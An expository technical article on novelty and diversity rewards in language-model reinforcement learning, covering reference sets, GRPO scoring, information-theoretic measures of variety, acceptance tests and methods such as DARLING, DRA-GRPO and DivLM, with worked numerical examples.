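# Choosing what novelty is measured against in language model training

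## How a novelty reward works and what it needs to be compared with

A novelty reward is a part of a language model's training signal that rises as the model's output differs more from a chosen collection of other texts, called the *reference set*. Developers add one when they want varied or original answers, because ordinary training for quality tends to make a model's answers alike. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) call novelty "nebulous without a reference point". The choice of reference set matters because the same sentence can be new compared with one set but not another. Four reference sets are common: the model's other answers to the same prompt in the same training step, a store of its earlier answers, human-written text, and the output of other models.

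### Training on sampled responses

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model, viewed as this distribution, the *policy*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities by trying out responses and scoring them. At each step, the training program draws several responses from the policy for each prompt in a batch. The responses to one prompt form a *group*. The program gives each response a number, the *reward*, and changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. For an essay, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

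Much of the work on novelty rewards builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the group as the yardstick. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage* of a response with reward $r_i$ is

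$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each bad one gets −1.73.

Only differences in reward within the group affect learning. If all eight responses earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero, and Kim and No (2026) point out in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* that such a group contributes little or nothing to learning. A prompt whose eight responses are all equally novel therefore produces no push toward novelty, however high their scores, because the part of the reward they share cancels out.

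GRPO scores each sample against the others for the same prompt, so it often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 8 for general instructions and dropped the division by the standard deviation, which they argue amplifies noise when rewards are finely graded.

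The remaining component is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model that training started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability now and its probability at the start. A weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and helps stop it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Papers call the starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to the reference set of a novelty reward.

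### Why anyone pays for novelty

Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's outputs less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a model family with published intermediate versions, using 15 tasks and 16 answers per prompt. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average cosine distance between answers to the same prompt. This distance is 0 when the embeddings all point the same way. It fell from 0.32 in the raw model to 0.12 in the finished version that reasons before answering and 0.11 in the one that answers directly. Versions that went straight from the raw model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original diversity on average, so in this family most of the loss came from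 the tuning stages before reinforcement learning.

A novelty reward also has to counteract preferences that the raw model learned in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tuned a raw Llama model on about a thousand instruction examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the tuned model did not use the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48% of samples. The model began to use an implausible metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning reveals and amplifies preferences already present from pretraining.

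### The time metaphor as a worked example

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) popularised the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", now a standard example, and printed many pairs of nearly identical answers about rivers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to a closely matching prompt from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a pickpocket in 16.4%, a weaver in 13.6% and an ocean in 0.9%. These shares overlap because some answers offered several comparisons. They dispute the earlier claim that answers fall into two clusters, and find one dominant image with a long tail of rare ones.

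The simplified example below uses invented numbers. Suppose that every response to the prompt falls into one of four *answer classes*, sets of responses that count as the same answer, and that the group size is 8.

| | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (probability) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Archive of past samples (count) | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Human writers (share) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
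| Another model (share) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A group of eight contains on average 5.6 rivers, 1.6 thieves, 0.64 oceans and 0.16 looms. About 85% of groups contain no loom, and in those groups no reward, however large, can directly reinforce one.

### Four things to be different from

The easiest reference set to obtain is the group itself. The training program has already drawn the eight responses, so it can compare each with the other seven without storing or collecting anything else. This rewards variety among responses to one prompt at one training step. *Ask to Distill* (2026), which trains a model to write questions, widens the comparison to the whole batch. A question loses reward when it belongs to a large cluster of similar questions from the same step. In both versions, a response's score depends on what else the policy happened to produce alongside it.

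An *archive* extends the comparison to past outputs and rewards what the policy has seldom produced before. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count how often each final answer has come up for each question, and they distinguish this historical exploration from variety within the latest samples. Archives differ in whether each prompt has its own and in how they phase out old entries. *ExTra* (2026) keeps a separate memory for each prompt and combines it with the current siblings. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) keeps a count for each cluster of questions and decays the counts after each batch, so a topic the model abandoned long ago gradually becomes novel again.

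A novelty reward that compares a model's output with human-written text uses a standard from outside the model and favors departures from what people write. The comparison might use a set of human answers to the same prompt, a large corpus, or just a table of word frequencies. Albalak and colleagues take up the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever produced them and ideas that are new in the whole history of human thought. An archive directly records what the model has already produced, but any human corpus is only a sample of what people have already thought. Albalak and colleagues settle for the first kind of novelty because the second is nearly impossible to verify outside a few areas, such as open problems in mathematics.

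A developer who wants a model that does not sound like the rest can measure novelty against the outputs of other models, which rewards departures from the common machine style. These outputs are easy to generate in bulk for the exact prompts used in training. For example, *GENIE* (2026), a method for measuring novelty in stories, uses 3,404 stories from 21 models, all written to the same 50 prompts as the stories under test. *GENIE* calls for naming this comparison set explicitly, because earlier measures often left it implicit.

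### Turning a comparison into a score

A novelty score is computed from a response and a reference set. Most scores in use take one of three forms.

The first approach counts matches. Li and colleagues score each response by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. In their illustration with four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug" and score 2/3 each, while the other two match nothing else and score 1. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) multiplies the advantage by $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of responses in the group that use the same solution strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Song and colleagues use $\sqrt{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the answer has appeared in the archive. All of these counts require a rule for deciding when two responses match. Song and colleagues can test whether two final answers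 are mathematically equal, but matching jokes or metaphors requires a classifier, and its mistakes lead to errors in the reward.

Measuring distance avoids the yes-or-no decision. The program embeds the response and every text in the reference set, then measures how far the response is from each text. Albalak and colleagues average the distance over the whole set. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests averaging over only the 16 closest of the 4,096 most recent correct responses. A response that copies a rare item in the reference set counts as novel under the first method but not the second, because it is far from the average member and very close to its nearest one.

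The third form is the negative logarithm of frequency, −log *p*, where *p* is the share of the reference set that matches. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) computes this quantity for words in two ways, from general language use and from the training data of the Pythia models, and correlates both with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. The score has no upper limit and is infinite for an answer that matches nothing in the reference set, so anyone who uses it as a reward must add a small floor to *p*.

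Scoring the four metaphors against the invented archive shows how the forms differ. For simplicity, the distance between two answers is 0 if they are in the same class and 1 otherwise.

| | Count, √(1/N) | Average distance | Distance to 16 nearest | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Thief | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Ocean | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Loom | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0 | 3.91 |

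Average distance mostly separates the river from everything else and gives an ocean and a loom nearly the same score. The logarithmic reward keeps rising as a class gets rarer. The nearest-neighbour score is zero for every class because the archive already holds at least 16 examples of each. With real embeddings, a new wording or a fifth image would score above zero.

The reference set can matter as much as the formula. The thief's −log *p* score is 1.61 against the archive, 0.92 against the human writers and 3.00 against the other model. Whichever set and formula they choose, designers normally reward novelty only in responses of adequate quality, because incoherent text resembles nothing in any reference set and, as *GENIE* notes, can score as highly novel.

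### Rewards that move

Some novelty rewards are *nonstationary*, meaning that the same response earns a different score later in training. One variant from Song and colleagues subtracts a constant, for instance 0.5, from $\sqrt{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the answer has appeared. With that constant, an answer scores +0.5 on its first appearance, zero on its fourth and −0.25 on its sixteenth. Scores measured against the other responses in a group also change, because the policy that generates those responses changes. Scores measured against a fixed collection of human text stay the same throughout training, as do scores measured against a sample from another model if the developer draws the sample only once.

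### Where a fixed reward leads

When the reward stays fixed, the end point of training has a closed form. Take one prompt and look for the policy π that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, starting from $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier λ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the short derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

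$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the result that Rafailov and colleagues also build on:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new policy reweights the old one's answers, so an answer that had zero probability before still has zero. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because only the difference between two rewards, divided by β, affects the relative odds of the two answers. The policy in the example prefers the river to the thief by 3.5 to 1. If the thief's reward is higher by β, that ratio shrinks by a factor of *e*, to about 1.3 to 1. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies the thief's odds by about 12, so the new policy prefers the thief by roughly 3.5 to 1. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy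 puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Some recipes have no penalty at all, and Karouzos and colleagues report that this is true of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage.

GRPO follows this formula only loosely. It divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, which amounts to using a different β for each prompt. The formula also requires a fixed $r$. When the group is the reference set, $r$ depends on the policy, so the new policy appears on both sides of the equation.

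## Deciding which kind of variety is wanted, and how it will be tested

Before choosing a reference set, a developer has to decide what should vary. Someone who asks a model for ten slogans wants ten different slogans. A publisher who orders a thousand stories, each on a different subject, wants a different hero in each one, but may not mind if the model would write much the same story when given the same subject twice. A model can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, and a reward that improves one can leave the other unchanged.

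*Within-prompt diversity* is how much responses to one prompt differ from each other, and *across-prompt diversity* is how much responses to different prompts differ in their words, names, plots or forms. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, calling them per-input and across-input diversity. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. To measure per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. To measure across-input diversity, they scored the first response to each prompt as a single set of 500, so repetition within a prompt could not affect the result.

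In their main comparison, Kirk and colleagues used two versions of a model that summarises Reddit posts. One learned only from example summaries, and the other went on to reinforcement learning from human preferences. The second version had much lower per-input diversity and slightly lower across-input diversity, on measures of both wording and meaning. They also found that a stronger KL penalty reduced per-input diversity further, even though the penalty holds the policy near its more varied starting point.

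### Total variety has two parts

An identity from information theory connects the two measurements. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the feature of the response that should vary, such as the hero's name. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ is the average of $-\log_2 p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the share of responses to all prompts together that use the name $y$. It expresses in bits how hard the name is to guess for someone who has not seen the prompt. The *conditional entropy* $H(Y \mid X)$ is the same quantity for someone who has seen the prompt, averaged over prompts. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the difference between them, which is how much the prompt reveals about the name. Hence

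$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

In words, total variety is the variety among responses to the same prompt plus the variety that comes from different prompts getting different responses.

Suppose two models each name the hero of a story for 100 equally common prompts. The *four-name model* picks evenly from the same four names on every prompt. Its $H(Y \mid X)$ is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and its $H(Y)$ is also 2 bits because the prompt reveals nothing about the name. The *fixed-name model* always gives the same name for a given prompt and a different name for each prompt. Its $H(Y \mid X)$ is 0, and its $H(Y)$ is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, all of it mutual information. A user who resamples a prompt can get a different name only from the four-name model, but a collection with one story per prompt would contain 100 different names from the fixed-name model and at most four from the other.

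The table shows the average share of each reference set that differs from a response. Each group has eight members, and the same policy filled the archives.

| Reference set | Four-name model | Fixed-name model |
|---|---|---|
| The other seven responses in the group | 0.75 | 0 |
| An archive kept for that prompt alone | 0.75 | 0 |
| The whole batch, eight responses to each of 100 prompts | 0.75 | 0.99 |
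| An archive shared by all prompts | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The link to the identity is exact for the −log *p* score. If the archive's frequencies match the policy's, the average score is $H(Y \mid X)$ against separate per-prompt archives and $H(Y)$ against a shared archive. Scoring against a shared archive therefore also rewards the policy for making its answers depend on the prompt.

When novelty is measured against human text or other models' outputs, the score depends on which names the model uses, not on how widely its choices are spread. Suppose one of the four names is Elara. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found Elara in 13.1% of them, while its rate in 2,700 contemporary novels rounded to zero per million words. A novelty reward based on those novels would score Elara as highly original on every prompt, while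 one based on other models' stories would score it lower.

These are average scores, and GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. All eight responses from the fixed-name model use the same name, so no reference set can change the model until a sample includes a different one. A shared archive doesn't change the four-name model either, because its four names are equally common there and so score the same. A fifth name would score higher, if the model ever produced one.

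### Why a new topic can satisfy a shared archive

A shared archive works for names because a prompt about beekeeping does not call for any particular name. Most of a response, however, depends on the prompt. An answer about beekeeping will differ from one about tax law whatever the policy does, and a score that compares whole responses counts that difference as novelty.

Embedding distances show the size of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues report a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between responses to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas. As distances, these are about 0.89 and 0.29. Suppose a shared archive holds equal numbers of responses to 100 prompts, and treat the medians as averages. An answer identical to everything the model has already written for its prompt has an average distance of 0.99 × 0.89 = 0.881 from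 the archive. An answer with a new idea has an average distance of 0.884. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with a different embedding model. The average distance was 0.101 between two responses from one model to one prompt, and 0.895 between random responses from the whole pool of prompts and models.

In a GRPO group, the topic contributes the same amount to the novelty score of all eight responses, so its contribution cancels out. This leaves a difference of 0.003, which is much smaller than the differences in quality that also affect the reward. The logged novelty score will still look high. If the policy chooses its own topics, as it does when it writes exam questions, the topic's contribution no longer cancels out, and changing the subject becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

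Measuring distance to the nearest entries helps only while the archive still holds responses to the same prompt. A more direct remedy is to store the feature that should not repeat. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) does this for names at generation time, without changing the model's weights. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names. A program then checks them against a running count of names from earlier stories in four languages and, in the strictest version, rejects any set that contains a name with a share of 2% or more. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% on average. Asking for several candidate sets reduced it by 89% without the count, and adding the count raised the reduction to 95%.

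### Repetition that a single user does not see

Hamilton and Mimno's stories all came from five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", so their study cannot show whether the repetition persists when the subject changes. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) tested this with poetry in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They paired each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 subjects, giving 3,720 combinations, such as a haiku about incarceration. For every combination, 19 models each wrote a prompt asking for the poem, so that no single wording could bias the results. Sixteen open-weight models then each answered all 70,680 prompts, producing about 1.13 million poems in total.

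Every one of the 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Other patterns were specific to one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems from the Gemma models and in no more than 2% of poems from any other model. Among the Ministral poems, 16.8% began "in twilight's hush". The models often added titles without being asked, and 1,219 poems from 11 models had the title "The Weight of Light".

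If a model overuses the word "light" in its poems, a person who asks for one poem will see nothing unusual, and someone who asks for eight poems on one subject may attribute the repetition to the subject. The overuse becomes obvious only when poems from different prompts are compared. A reward for variety within each group of poems written for the same prompt could fail to correct it, because eight poems can differ in imagery and structure and all contain "light".

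Matthews and Hamilton compared the models' poems with 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation. They measured the share of each corpus made up by its most frequent 1% of content words, counting a word once per poem. That share was 24.9% for the human poems and between 46.3% and 61.5% for the models. The comparison is rough because the human collection is not balanced by form or subject, and published poets are probably more inventive than most people. Each model also wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human set contains. A larger corpus has a larger vocabulary, so its top 1% includes more words and tends to cover more of the text. Some of the gap would remain even if the models wrote exactly as the poets do.

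### The acceptance test

An acceptance test checks whether training produced the variety that the developer named at the start. The developer sets aside *P* prompts that training never uses, then samples *k* responses to each from the starting model and from several *checkpoints*, the copies of the policy saved during training. The developer keeps temperature and length limits the same throughout. Kirk and colleagues used *P* = 500 and *k* = 16, which is a reasonable size. This gives 120 pairs of responses per prompt, enough for a stable average over the 500 prompts. But 16 responses are too few to show whether a rare answer has vanished from any one prompt, since an answer with a probability of 2% appears in only 28% of sets of 16.

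Five measurements cover the kinds of variety that the four reference sets reward.

| Measurement | Calculation | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt distinctness | Chance that two responses to one prompt match, averaged over prompts | The starting model, and human answers to the same prompts |
| Repetition across prompts | Chance that responses to two different prompts share a name, opening or plot | The starting model, and human texts on the same subjects |
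| Repetition of earlier checkpoints | Chance that a new response matches an earlier checkpoint's response to the same prompt | Two separate sets of samples from the earlier checkpoint |
| Overuse against human text | Rate of a word or name divided by its rate in human text | A second human sample of the same genre and length |
| Similarity to other models | Average distance to other models' responses to the same prompt | Distance between two responses from one model, and between responses to unrelated prompts |

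Not every project needs to pass all five tests. The first is decisive for the slogan writer, and the second for the publisher. Writing down the pass marks before training prevents a developer from choosing whichever measurement happened to improve.

The first two can use the same formula. The *collision probability* is the chance that two independent samples fall in the same answer class, and it equals the sum of the squared class probabilities. If $c_i$ of $n$ responses fall in class $i$, an unbiased estimate is

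$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Mozo Quesada and colleagues apply this formula to names across a whole corpus. A developer can measure within-prompt distinctness by computing the score for each prompt and averaging the results, and repetition across prompts by taking one response per prompt and computing the score once over that set. The four-name model scores about 0.25 both ways. The fixed-name model scores 1 within prompts and 0 across them. The expected value does not depend on the number of samples, so this measure avoids the size problem in the poetry comparison.

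A test for repeated names should count every name, not just those on a list of known favorites. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid their 20 most frequent names, the part of the collision probability due to known favorites fell from 0.070 to 0.002, but new favorites replaced them. Gemma called 44 characters Hemlock, and the collision probability from newly popular names reached 0.014, the highest of the eight strategies in the study. Total repetition still fell, but a check against only the original list would have made the ban look almost perfect.

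Measuring how often a policy repeats its earlier checkpoints can reveal a change that the first two measurements miss. The policy in the time-metaphor example (river 0.70, thief 0.20, ocean 0.08, loom 0.02) has a collision probability of 0.54. If training swaps the probabilities of river and thief, within-prompt distinctness doesn't change, since two new responses still match with probability 0.54. But a new response matches an old one with probability 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.29. Two sets of samples from the old policy would have matched at 0.54, so the drop to 0.29 shows that the policy has moved away from its earlier responses, even though it still has one dominant answer.

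Distance scores need a demanding baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which almost never score that high. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs also exceed 0.8 when the two responses express different ideas. A developer who wants new ideas should therefore use a baseline of answer pairs that people or a classifier has judged to express different ideas.

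To compare models, Qiu and colleagues place the distance between models on a scale set by two others:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two responses from one model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between random responses from the whole pool. An $N$ of 1 means that another model's response is, on average, no farther away than the model's own next attempt. Measured with embeddings, these distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895 for the 18 models tested, so $N$ is about 0.905. A successful novelty reward can make $N$ misleading. If training raised $D_{\text{intra}}$ to 0.15 and left the other distances unchanged, $N$ would rise to 0.965, as if the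 models had become more alike. The developer should report the three distances along with the ratio.

The choice of feature matters as much as the choice of baseline. In an example from Karouzos and colleagues, on story writing in Olmo 3, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the raw model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Embeddings can also miss variety in form, so anyone who wants that variety has to measure it directly. When Qiu and colleagues asked people how similar pairs of responses were in form, the ratings did not correlate significantly with embedding similarity (0.14) but correlated clearly with whether both responses used lists (0.59).

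Errors also add variety, so the test should measure distinctness among acceptable responses as well as among all responses. Karouzos and colleagues did this on tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity also appeared among correct responses. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% did, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

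### When the scores improve and the exercises stay the same

A policy can improve on general measures of diversity and still not produce the variety its users need. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied models that write mathematics problems and comments on student essays. Their human baselines were 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. They also sorted every text by what it asks the student to do, such as compute an answer, construct a graph or analyse someone else's mistake.

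With plain instructions, 81% of the mathematics problems the models wrote required a computation, against 49% of the human set. In essay feedback, 73% of the models' comments were requests for a mechanical fix such as a spelling correction, against 48% of the teachers' comments. The researchers then tried two prompting methods that request 20 varied responses at once. For the leading commercial models, average overlap in wording fell by 34% and embedding similarity by 28%. On mathematics problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an embedding similarity of 0.342, slightly more varied than the human set's 0.347, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have concluded that the prompting had worked.

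The mix of exercises changed much less. Across the models, computation fell to 64% of problems, still well above the human share. Problems that require students to analyse reasoning, connect representations or create something of their own stayed about as rare as before. Much of the added variety was superficial. In mathematics, 25% to 51% of the commercial models' improvement in wording disappeared after Tan and colleagues replaced names, variables and numbers with neutral labels.

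Training gave a similar result. The researchers trained two small open models on the human texts, and separately on pairs that marked the human text as better than a model's. Embedding similarity fell by 21% and 16% on average, but computation and construction together still made up 96% of the mathematics problems. Neither method used a novelty reward, so the study does not show that such a reward would fail in the same way. But a reward based on embedding distance would have reinforced these same changes in the models' output.

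Tan and colleagues took several precautions that an acceptance test can copy. They drew 20 samples of model output, each the same size as the human set, so that neither sample size nor chance in a single draw could explain a difference. They discarded unsolvable or inaccurate texts before measuring diversity. Three language models judged each text. People reviewed all 1,616 mathematics cases in which the three models disagreed, and overturned the majority verdict in 26% of them.

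Model judges are a poor guide to creativity, though they may be good enough to spot an unsolvable problem. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 100 human stories and 100 AI stories without knowing who wrote them. People rated the two groups similarly for creativity, averaging 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model gave every AI story a 5. Seven common automatic metrics also tracked human ratings poorly, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2.

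Some human reading is therefore necessary, and more of it than developers may expect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave three readers pairs of stories, one from the ordinary model and one from their strictest method, and asked which had the more natural character names. Of 12 pairs, the readers preferred the strictest method in six and the ordinary model in two, and tied on four. A split of six to two could easily be chance. If readers prefer one version three times out of four, a test needs about 30 pairs without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

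## Measuring against the other samples for the same prompt

Rewarding variety within a group takes four steps. The training program samples *n* responses to a prompt, decides which of them count as the same answer (or how similar each pair is), scores each response by how rare it is in the group, and combines that score with a quality score. GRPO then subtracts the group mean and updates the policy as usual. The novelty score has to differ between responses because GRPO cancels a diversity bonus that the whole group shares, as Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*.

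As a running example, suppose that eight answers to the time-metaphor prompt include five rivers, two thieves and one ocean.

### Counting matches

The programming jokes that illustrated match counting earlier come from DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a method that Li and colleagues developed. If $m_i$ is the number of responses in the same class as response $i$, including $i$ itself, and $q_i$ is its quality score, the diversity score and the reward are

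$$D_i = \frac{n - m_i}{n-1}, \qquad R_i = q_i\, D_i$$

In the example, each river has a diversity score of 3/7, each thief 6/7 and the ocean 1. A response that matches all the other samples gets no reward, however good it is.

Li and colleagues trained two classifiers to decide which responses match. The one for general prompts learned from people's judgments of whether two responses were equivalent. An earlier classifier trained on the same judgments could process only 512 tokens, too few for long answers, so theirs processes up to 8,192. For mathematics, they had a large language model label pairs of solutions, then trained a smaller model on the labels. This classifier compares whole solutions, so two solutions with the same final answer can still count as different.

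In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real chats, using a reward model to score quality. They tested variety on NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten samples for an open-ended prompt. They tested quality partly with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares the model's answers with those of another model.

| | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers out of 10 |
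|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, quality only, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, and DARLING kept them all. In a 70-billion-parameter model, distinct answers rose from 2.95 to 4.26 with DARLING and fell to 2.31 with quality-only training. DARLING's advantage in quality is less clear, because it also drops the division by the standard deviation, and that change alone accounts for more than half of the gap in win rate. On competition mathematics, DARLING beat ordinary GRPO at two model sizes, by 3.5 and 1.9 points on the first attempt and by 7.6 and 10.2 points when one correct answer in 128 attempts was enough.

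Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity because the two scores have different scales, so one could dominate a plain sum. Standardizing both scores and then adding them worked almost as well, with 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2%. Multiplication can reward duplicates when the reward model gives negative scores. If quality is −2, a unique response gets −2 and one of five matching responses gets −0.86, so the duplicate gets the higher reward. A developer can avoid this by first converting quality to a number between 0 and 1. Albalak and colleagues do this with a logistic function in a baseline that resembles DARLING but uses average cosine distance for diversity.

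### Dividing by similarity

A program can also skip the yes-or-no decision and use the cosine similarity $s(i,j)$ between the embeddings of two responses. In the method of Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)}$$

If similarity were exactly 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the denominator would equal the size of the class. If all the samples were also of equal quality, each river would receive 1/5, each thief 1/2 and the ocean 1, so each class would total 1 however often the policy produced it. Ordinary training gives common solutions more total weight because the policy samples them more often. The method corrects for this by dividing by an estimate of how common each solution is.

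Subtracting the group mean can give correct solutions a negative advantage. Suppose a group has five matching correct solutions, one different correct solution and two wrong ones. The matching solutions each get a reward of 0.2, the different one gets 1 and the wrong ones get 0, so the mean is 0.25. The five matching solutions then have an advantage of −0.05, and training makes their correct method less likely. The effect is weaker with real embeddings, because all solutions to one problem resemble each other. A solution with a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other seven has its reward divided by 6.6. At a similarity of 0.7 the divisor is 5.9, so the more unusual solution's reward is only 12% higher.

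The gains are modest. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 7,000 problems, the adjustment raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.9 points with GRPO, and by 2.2 points, to 58.2%, with a variant that omits the standard deviation. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, the gain with that variant was 0.8 points. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 6.7 points on AIME24, amounts to two more problems out of 30. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of greater variety.

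### Equal shares of chosen categories

A third design specifies which features should vary. For short stories, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses genre, style, tone and named entities such as characters. In its method, DivLM, a language model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral). The model's labels matched human labels 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people.

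The target is an equal share of the group for every category. With *K* categories, that is $n/K$ stories each. If this is a whole number, a story whose category appears $\xi$ times scores

$$S = 1 - \frac{|\xi - n/K|}{n - n/K}$$

If the target count is not a whole number, the whole numbers just above and below it both count as on target, with a small deduction when too many categories have the same count.

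Names need a different formula because there is no fixed list of them. Let $Q_i$ be the names in story $i$ and $g(v)$ the number of stories in the group that contain name $v$. The score is

$$R_{\text{names}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{v \in Q_i} \frac{g(v)-1}{n-1}\right)^{h}$$

where *h* controls how sharply repetition lowers the score. The inner fraction is the share of the other stories that use the same name. A cap on the number of names limits what a story can gain by burying a common name among many rare ones. DivLM averages the four scores and adds the result to the reward only if the story's quality reaches a threshold. Below it, only quality counts.

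Across two model families, DivLM raised diversity measures by more than 9% on average compared with alternative methods. Not all of this gain can be attributed to the reward, because DivLM first trains the model further on 18 million tokens of creative writing, which is also meant to increase variety.

The three designs disagree about the example group. The last row treats the four metaphors as DivLM categories, with no loom present.

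| | River (5 of 8) | Thief (2 of 8) | Ocean (1 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING, diversity score | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DRA-GRPO, perfect embeddings and quality 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DivLM, equal shares | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

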